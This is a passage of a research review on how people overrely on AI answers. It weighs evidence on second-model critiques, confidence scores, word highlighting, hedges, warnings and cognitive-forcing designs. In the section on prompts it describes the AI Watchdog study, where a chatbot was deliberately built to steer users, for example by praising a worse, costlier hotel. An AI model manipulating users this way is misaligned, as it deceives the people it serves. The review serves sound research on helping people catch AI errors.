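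The results for verdicts might also be better on easier sentences. The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the full set, and following its verdicts works better when they are seldom wrong.

Even offering a choice of answers can mislead people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This helped them when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Seeing the two answers didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

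#### Explanations alongside the evidence

Explanations may do less harm when people can open the evidence on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI called each claim true or false and was wrong half the time. People could use its verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they could open each of the two documents behind the verdict with one click.

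In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far higher share than usually open links. They had a task to complete and could open the documents without leaving the page, so people browsing at home would probably open fewer.

Adding a written explanation to the verdict and certainty score reduced the share of people who opened every document from 83% to between 55% and 57%. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. The rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with one that justified the verdict, and 32.1% with one that explained why the AI was more or less certain.

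This differs from the result with extracted facts, where explanations made people much more likely to accept wrong answers. The most likely reason is that Irons and colleagues gave people an explanation instead of the source text, while Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave people both. Some participants in the latter study said that comparing the two helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. However, every group in that study could open the documents, so it can't show how much the documents themselves reduced errors.

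#### Evidence can mislead too

Evidence and verdicts partly overlap, because choosing what to quote involves judgment. A quote about a medicine's benefits can be accurate and still leave out the warning in the next sentence about who shouldn't take it.

People can also misread evidence, and more of it doesn't help if they can't tell which part would count against the answer. When Warren, Shklovski and colleagues hid the names of the sources, some participants treated documents as more credible because they contained statistics. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and some misinterpreted evidence of it.

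### When a second model does help

A second model's opinion can still help people, especially if they couldn't otherwise judge the answer at all. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers in the United States, few of whom knew much Spanish, to judge Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. For each of 20 translations, they decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by someone bilingual. They then saw one of four kinds of feedback and decided again:

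- *Error highlights:* a quality-checking model marked suspected mistakes in the Spanish text.
- *A written critique:* a language model assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- *Back-translation:* Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- *A question table:* a model wrote questions about the English original, then answered them once from the original and once from the back-translation.

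For example, a question table might list "How long should the patient stay at home?" with "ten days" from the original next to "two days" from the translation. The reader can see the conflict without knowing Spanish.

The written critique significantly improved people's decisions, so a second model's opinion isn't always harmful. A second look alone can't explain the improvement, because people who saw error highlights also took one and didn't improve significantly. The experiment with extracted facts differed in an important way, because Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify the answer, while Ki and colleagues asked it to assess the translation.

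The question table improved decisions significantly more than the critique did. People also found the table the least mentally demanding and the most helpful. The critique and the error highlights led people to change more of their decisions, including more that had been right. A model wrote the table and readers used it to reach their own verdict, so the study supports both using a second model and giving people something to compare.

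Critiques also helped in an earlier experiment described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), where people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Critiques have a lot of room to help because nearly all unaided reviewers can miss a flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions a test at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

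A person who finds more flaws with a critic's help may still add nothing to what the critic finds alone. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to find mistakes, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In such a case, a company might catch as many errors by acting on the critic's findings directly.

#### Choosing the second model

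A second model helps most when it is capable and makes different mistakes from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had only models review them. The model that wrote the work and GPT-5.4, which is from another company, each reviewed it once and together caught 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, together caught 42.7%.

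Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance. The gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from combining different models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so when two models found no errors, that was far from proof that the work was right.

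Agreement between models can also hide errors. Song cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If someone pastes one chatbot's answer into another, the second may therefore confirm a mistake because it makes the same one.

Other second models raise too many false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models that review chip-design code and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. HallOumi was also too strict with health answers. Following such a reviewer wastes time on work that was already correct, and people who tire of its false alarms may ignore its correct warnings.

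*RTLReviewBench* recommends treating a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify. This is much easier if the reviewer points to the exact line it flags as wrong and shows the evidence against it. A critique like "the answer says ten days, but the source says two" takes a few seconds to check, while "this answer may contain inaccuracies" leaves the person to search the whole answer for errors.

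## Do confidence scores and warnings send people to the right places?

Few people have time to check every sentence of a long answer, so a signal that marks the doubtful parts could save them a lot of work. If an AI summary of a mortgage offer marked the early repayment fee as uncertain, the reader might look up only that figure. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents rated it as important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice.

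A confidence score or warning helps only if it marks claims that are wrong and people respond by checking them. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. A reader has time for 20 checks, and each check of a wrong claim has an 80% chance of catching the error. If she picks claims at random, she will catch 1.6 errors on average. If the AI marks 20 claims as doubtful and seven of them are wrong, she will catch an average of 5.6 by checking those 20. But if she checks only five of the marked claims and trusts the rest of the report, she will catch an average of 1.4, slightly fewer than with 20 random checks.

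### Do the scores track errors?

Developers can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities a model gave to the words it wrote. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, or generate several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that about 90% of the claims scored at 90% are correct. But even perfectly calibrated scores may not help readers decide which claims to check. If 90% of an AI's claims are right and it scores every claim at 90%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but all the same. An overconfident AI can be more useful if it gives 99% to claims that are nearly always right and 95% to claims that are often wrong.

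The confidence that models state in words or numbers has often been unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are long out of date, and some scores from newer systems do help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, the AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was right much less often when its confidence was low.

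### Scores for an answer, a step or a word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters which part of an answer a score applies to. They asked 192 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed everyone the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

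The researchers randomly assigned participants to four equal groups. One saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

- *Whole answer:* a bar with a single percentage, which the model had stated for its answer.
- *Reasoning steps:* a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- *Words:* red shading that was darker for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

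| Average | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

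None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people about six percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People may have treated the unshaded words as safe. Villavicencio and colleagues describe the shading as a form of local reassurance.

Word probabilities are also an imperfect guide to errors. They partly reflect the choice of wording, so a model may split its probability between "big" and "large" even when the fact is certain. A model may also give a high probability to every word of a common misconception. Some participants found that the shading helped them see what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

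People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches than people who saw no uncertainty information. The paper gives conflicting percentages for the clicks, so it is unclear how many fewer links they clicked. Twelve of the 48 people in the reasoning-step group said they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. One said this was because the AI had already summarised all the key information.

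The step scores may still have helped people choose what to check. People who saw them clicked and searched less often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. Making fewer checks without a measurable loss of accuracy could mean less effort, but people didn't finish significantly faster.

The diagram may have discouraged checking because it showed arguments as well as scores. The experiment compared three whole displays, so it can't isolate the effect of more detailed scores. The researchers also didn't adjust the model's scores, even when it was overconfident about a wrong answer, so more accurate scores might have worked better.

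Even so, accurate scores may not be enough when the subject is hard. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers. This was probably an improvement, because the group without uncertainty information rated its confidence above 4 out of 5 but got about a third of the questions wrong.

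#### When highlights make people reject more

Highlighting words had nearly the opposite effect in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024). They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be wrong.

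One group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. Another group saw the same reminder under every piece of advice, telling them to verify the information. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| What came with the advice | People followed right advice | People followed wrong advice |
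|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |

Highlights significantly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance. Based on these results, highlights would improve decisions only if more than about 44% of the advice that contradicted people's first answers was wrong. People also took longer with the highlights and considered the advice less accurate and less helpful.

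It isn't clear why highlights increased agreement in one experiment and reduced it in the other, because the two differed in many ways. Participants in the LSAT experiment had already chosen an answer, so doubtful advice gave them a reason to keep it. Those answering medical questions saw the AI's answer first and could adjust how many words were highlighted. In both experiments, highlights had a clearer effect on how often people accepted the AI's answers overall than on how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

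Highlights may be more useful when they predict what a person will need to change than when they show the probability of each word. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers finished tasks faster when the display highlighted code likely to need editing.

### What people think "confidence" means

A score can track errors well and still mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs with labels such as "high confidence" and percentages such as 85%. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant:

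- *The chance that the answer is right.* This is how researchers usually define a confidence score.
- *The share of the answer that is right.* On this reading, 85% means that some of the answer is definitely wrong.
- *How closely the answer follows its source.* An answer could then score 100% and still repeat an error from the source.
- *A sign that the AI has already checked.* One participant said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

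Several people switched between these meanings in the same interview. The last meaning is probably the most harmful, because it leads people to treat a rough estimate as a reason not to check. Another participant used confidence in a way closer to what its designers would hope, to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some pointed out that a percentage is still vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it. They often wanted sources as well, to see why an answer had received its score.

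#### The large experiment

Warren and colleagues then tested several designs on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

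Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest had source icons, alone or with a sentence saying, for example, that plant experts agreed on the advice.

The confidence indicators had small effects. Among people who saw one, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers was about as large (3.77 and 3.62). Medical answers got slightly lower ratings than the others.

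Confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. This isn't surprising, because they then had little use for a confidence score.

The high and low scores influenced people about equally whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers had shown high and low scores with both kinds of answer, so the scores carried no information about accuracy. The experiment shows that a confidence indicator can slightly change how accurate an answer seems, but not whether an indicator that tracked accuracy would help people find errors. Participants gave their impressions of a screenshot, with no links to open and no decision to make, so we also don't know whether a low score would have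 led any of them to check the answer.

Learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points on average, and by more when the answer had come with a high-confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that companies might therefore prefer cautious scores. But giving low scores to many right answers would create the same false-alarm problem as an overly strict second model.

### Ranking the doubtful passages

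People need to know which passages are doubtful and which to check first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. A passage can be as short as a date or as long as a paragraph. The tool can also mark two sentences that seem to contradict each other.

To build the ranking, the researchers used a language model with web search to label 7,059 passages from 150 AI answers by whether they had support. They trained a simple statistical model to predict those labels from signals recorded while the AI was writing. For most passages, the priority score is 1 minus the predicted probability of support, so a passage with a 30% chance of being supported scores 0.7 and appears above a passage with an 80% chance, at 0.2.

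Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two long answers, about people, historical events or scientific ideas, before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could make up to five checks on each answer. A check could mean opening a Wikipedia page, asking another model, postponing a judgment, or rejecting a claim from their own knowledge. Each person used U-Lens for one answer. For the other, they saw every sentence labeled with low, medium or high support, based on the same statistical model U-Lens uses.

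| Average | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without an error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Accuracy of judgments about the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.6 | 2.8 |

U-Lens clearly helped people direct their checks to passages that contained errors. The difference in the accuracy of their judgments could be due to chance, but people can catch more errors by checking more of the passages that contain them, even if each judgment is no more accurate. If people judged passages with errors as accurately as they judged all the passages they checked, they would have correctly identified about 3.5 errors with U-Lens and 2.0 with sentence labels.

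Thirteen participants said the tool also drew their attention to possible errors in details they would normally have assumed were right, such as someone's birthplace. Others said the sentence labels marked too many sentences and left them to work out what was wrong in each. Mei and colleagues changed the ranking, the size of the passages and the explanations together, so the study can't show which made the difference. It also had no group without any signal, so we can't tell whether sentence labels are better than nothing.

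The conditions favoured a tool like this because the answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the researchers left out answers with almost no errors. If a long answer had only one wrong passage, most of the five checks would find no error, even with an excellent ranking.

A ranking may also lead people to miss errors in the text it doesn't mark. Six participants worried that U-Lens made their reading fragmented or less complete. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another said that when they weren't in a hurry, they did extra work to see whether the tool had missed anything. A product could reduce this risk by stating plainly that unmarked text may still be wrong, or by occasionally asking people to check some of it.

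### Hedged wording

Some chatbots express doubt in the answer itself, with phrases such as "probably" or "I think". This takes no extra screen space, but the phrases are imprecise. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that their meaning depends heavily on context and that they often fail to match a model's internal confidence.

Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the phrasing of uncertainty affected how likely people were to rely on a model's wrong answers. "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

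People may not notice milder hedges. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain or a child's fever. Some replies were worded with certainty and others tentatively. For the ten replies with accurate advice, people rated how confident the chatbot sounded at 5.39 out of 7 when the wording was certain and 5.33 when it was tentative.

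One of the tentative replies to someone with a headache and disturbed vision was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers classed this advice as inaccurate, but 36% of participants thought it was accurate. The word "probably" expresses some doubt, but "just" implies there is no need to worry. A more useful reply would give other possible causes and explain when to see a doctor.

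The study is only exploratory. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, and the researchers compared different replies instead of changing only the tone of the same reply. They also judged which advice was accurate without having a clinician check it.

Hedges should work better when they reflect how likely the model is to be right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment that matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between people's confidence in the answers and the model's accuracy. But hedges may be missing when people most need them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* summarises research finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

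### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

A standing warning can't tell people which answer to check. At best, it makes them more careful in general.

The most direct test of a warning found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback that argued for the other and was presented as ChatGPT's. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice with ChatGPT's usual warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

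This doesn't prove that warnings are useless, because the students rarely followed the advice even without one, which left little room for a warning to make them more cautious. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of a student changing their answer or more than doubled them. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial could measure whether students took advice but not whether they caught errors.

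The reminder in the LSAT experiment worked better. People followed wrong advice less often (44% against 56%) and right advice at least as often, so it helped them tell the two apart. The researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources, so the reminder can't have worked by getting them to look for evidence. It may have prompted them to think through the question again.

That benefit may not last or carry over to other tasks. When the same participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, the reminder didn't significantly improve their ability to separate good advice from bad. Each person also saw the reminder only four times, while someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would see a warning attached to every answer more than 3,600 times a year. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, where people learn to ignore a warning that appears repeatedly,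 usually when nothing is wrong.

In the study by Denecke and Gabarron, people were not consistently more cautious when a reply included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for those without. This comparison is weak because six of the seven replies with a disclaimer gave accurate advice, while half of the replies without one were inaccurate. People may have wanted a second opinion because the advice looked wrong, regardless of whether it came with a disclaimer.

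Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Doubting AI in general does little to help readers who can't tell which sentence is wrong. In one of the studies, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

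Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a chatbot that often confuses the rules of different UK nations could show a warning only when a question depends on where the user lives. A reader in Scotland would then know what to check, and the warning would appear rarely enough to be noticed.

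## Does prompting or requiring people to check work?

Prompting people to check an AI answer, or making them stop and think before they can accept it, sometimes reduces overreliance. But the effects vary a lot between experiments, and the most demanding designs haven't been the most effective. Some designs may also make people less likely to use correct answers, which does more harm when the AI is usually right.

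Readers can ignore a standing warning without doing anything. Other designs ask more of them. Suppose an AI assistant tells a shop worker that a customer is entitled to a refund. From least to most demanding, the shop's software could add:

- *An optional tool.* A button next to the answer looks up the refund policy. This makes checking easier, but a worker who has no doubts can skip it.
- *A prompt to check.* A message asks whether the receipt is recent enough. It is meant to raise a doubt while the worker can still act on it.
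- *A delay.* The AI's answer appears after 30 seconds. The worker may form a view while waiting and then compare it with the answer.
- *A required first answer.* The worker has to decide before seeing what the AI recommends. This stops the AI's answer from anchoring the decision, and a disagreement gives the worker a reason to look again.
- *A required reason.* The worker has to write down why the AI's answer is right, and may notice that there is no good reason to think so.

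Cognitive forcing makes people think or commit to a judgment before they can accept an AI output, for example by imposing a delay or requiring them to give their own answer first or explain their reasons. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly.

### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. In the study, 199 Americans looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carb one that tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it did not recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

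Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, in which they had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. Another group had no AI. Each person tried two designs, in random order. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove, with the three forcing designs combined.

| Average | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
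|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting or answering first works better than clicking a button.

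Forcing also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. People did better when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, with accuracy on those meals falling from about 72% to 67%.

#### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate advice, and their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with immediate advice. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

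The main evidence for this conclusion is a correlation between liking and trusting a system less and doing better when the AI was wrong. But catching the AI's mistakes may have led people to like and trust it less.

Even mild dislike could lead people to stop using a product. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in fields such as healthcare may be more willing to tolerate them.

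#### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality trait, the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thought. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. Among those who scored high, forcing reduced how often they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

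The researchers worry that forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who like thinking hard (the high group) and people who don't (the low group). The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. But the share of fully right answers rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and only from 3% to 6% in the low group. People in the low group may have noticed the AI's mistake but put less work into finding the best replacement.

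The high group benefited most from the forcing designs but liked and trusted them significantly less than immediate advice. The low group rated both about the same.

### Optional and required buttons in a chatbot

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested verification buttons on a chatbot that gave false health information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. They told the 477 participants that the study was a test of a new health assistant, and each participant sent it one prompt. The researchers randomly assigned people to either a more conversational or a less conversational chatbot, with one of four designs: no verification feature, a warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing.

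McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the people who had the optional button used it. That is far more often than people open sources in everyday browsing. But these participants saw only one answer and thought they were testing a new product. They would probably click much less often after seeing many answers.

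The warning icon alone didn't lower trust. Only people who clicked a button found the false information less credible. People who already doubted the answer had more reason to click the optional button, which may explain some of that difference. The required button removes this choice, so comparing everyone who had it with everyone who had no button would be a fairer test.

Apart from clicks, the experiment measured how credible people found the answers, but not what they did with the advice. Every answer was false, so lower credibility always counted as an improvement, even if the button would have made people doubt true answers just as much.

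The people who most need verification tools may also skip them when they are optional. Yazan (2026) found that whether people verify an answer depends more on how much they already trust chatbots than on the answer itself.

### A prompt or a written reply

Requiring people to respond to a prompt isn't necessarily better than letting them dismiss it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to steer each person ten times. For example, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had worse ratings.

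In two of the groups, a cartoon dog barked when a separate model detected an attempt to steer the user. The dog named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reflect. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| What people saw | Attempts to steer them that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No dog | 71.7% |
| A prompt they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A prompt they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

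The dismissible prompt significantly reduced how often people went along with the chatbot. The required reply didn't, but it wasn't significantly worse than the dismissible prompt. With only 30 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether writing a reply undermined the prompt or added nothing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have taken attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message.

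The experiment measured choices, which is stronger evidence than trust ratings, but nobody had to pay for the worse hotel. It also tested whether people resist manipulation, not whether they detect factual errors. People could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80% never flagged any of the chatbot's attempts to steer them. The dismissible prompt therefore changed what people chose without making them noticeably better at identifying what was wrong.

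It succeeded while standing warnings had poor results, perhaps because it appeared next to a suspicious message and named a specific problem. Two other groups read a briefing about the chatbot's tactics before they started, but this didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot's suggestions.

### Questions about an AI's plan

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most tests of ways to reduce overreliance ask people to choose between right and wrong options. Writing is harder to judge because a draft can be well written but take the wrong approach. Many AI systems now show their planned steps, which people can inspect as well as the finished text.

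Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, such as an analysis of reviews of a productivity app. Three of the plans contained a seeded error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups:

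- *Assumptions:* people picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed.
- *What if:* people picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- *Both:* people answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- *No question:* people clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers compared the feedback with the known errors to measure whether people caught them.

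People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". One reason may be that everyone had to rate the draft twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so even the group without a question had a strong reason to think.

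A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question, which contradicts their main results. Their description also reverses the order of all four groups and says people did better on the plans with errors than on those without, the opposite of the raw scores. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback, in which case the assumptions question more than halved the odds of inaccurate feedback. Without that correction, the study is good evidence that some questions work better than others, but weak evidence that any of them works better than no question.

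Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question might help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The question led them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information the task hadn't provided. Participants also often returned to source material they had skipped. Some saw the what-if question as more work, and one said "it interrupted my thought process".

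People thought answering both questions was more helpful than answering either one alone, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of errors they missed. Overall workload, measured with five of the six NASA-TLX scales, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### When more thought isn't enough

Forcing also failed in a 2026 *Scientific Reports* experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, as summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. In the experiment, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. None of the three forcing designs reduced the influence of the AI's bias on people's decisions. This was particularly true of people low in need for cognition.

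One possible reason is that bias is hard to see in a single case. Someone looking at a photo of a meal can see the rice that the AI missed, but a description of one patient may not show that the AI would have judged a similar patient differently. On the cost-benefit account, forcing may get more people to check, but it doesn't make each check more likely to succeed.

Making people work out the evidence for themselves can even be less effective than showing it to them. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of the explanation for an AI's suggestion, so that they would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong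 and colleagues note that partial explanations were less effective than showing the complete solution. This fits the maze experiments, where people caught more mistakes when the display made the mistakes obvious.

### Do the effects last?

The experiments were too short to show what happens once people get used to a forcing step. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, the writing-plan experiment took about an hour, and participants in Liao and Sundar's study sent only one prompt.

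The best available evidence comes from computer security. According to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, people pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly, although changing how the warnings look can slow this decline. People are also more likely to disregard a message that interrupts a task than one that arrives at a quieter moment. Designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

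Forcing may lose its effect in a similar way. *Who Does What?* notes some research finding that cognitive forcing can make people more likely to defer to a machine, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. A user may learn to click a required button without reading, look at their phone during a delay, enter a careless first guess, or paste in the same reason every time. The product's records would still show every check as completed, and sign-off duties at work carry the same risk.

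People who get into the habit of clicking through a button without thinking lose its benefit, but they also stop spending much time on it. A 30-second delay, however, still takes 30 seconds even if people think little during it.

### When are the errors avoided worth the cost?

The meal results give a rough idea of when forcing pays. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, 100 decisions would turn out like this:

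| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Right decisions gained | Right decisions lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.6 | 3.0 | +4.6 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 4.9 | −4.5 |

Forcing breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time, though rounding in the published averages means the figure could be from about 16% to 25%. The loss on right answers could be due to chance, in which case forcing would look better. But the table shows why a design that helps with an unreliable AI might reduce accuracy with a reliable one.

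Forcing people to check can still be worthwhile at a low error rate if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. At a 10% error rate, accepting a wrong answer would have to do at least 2.4 times as much harm. This could easily be true of a medicine dose, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.

A 30-second delay on each of 100 answers would also add 50 minutes of waiting. If 10 of the answers were wrong, and the delay reduced overreliance as much as the forcing designs did on average, people would follow 1.6 fewer wrong answers, or one fewer for about every 31 minutes of waiting.

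Requiring people to answer first can take even longer, and it may backfire when they are in a hurry. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, starting without the chatbot helped only people who had plenty of time. People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. That could be why the medical students in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues rarely changed their diagnosis. But every student answered first, so the trial can't show whether doing so made them less willing to change it.

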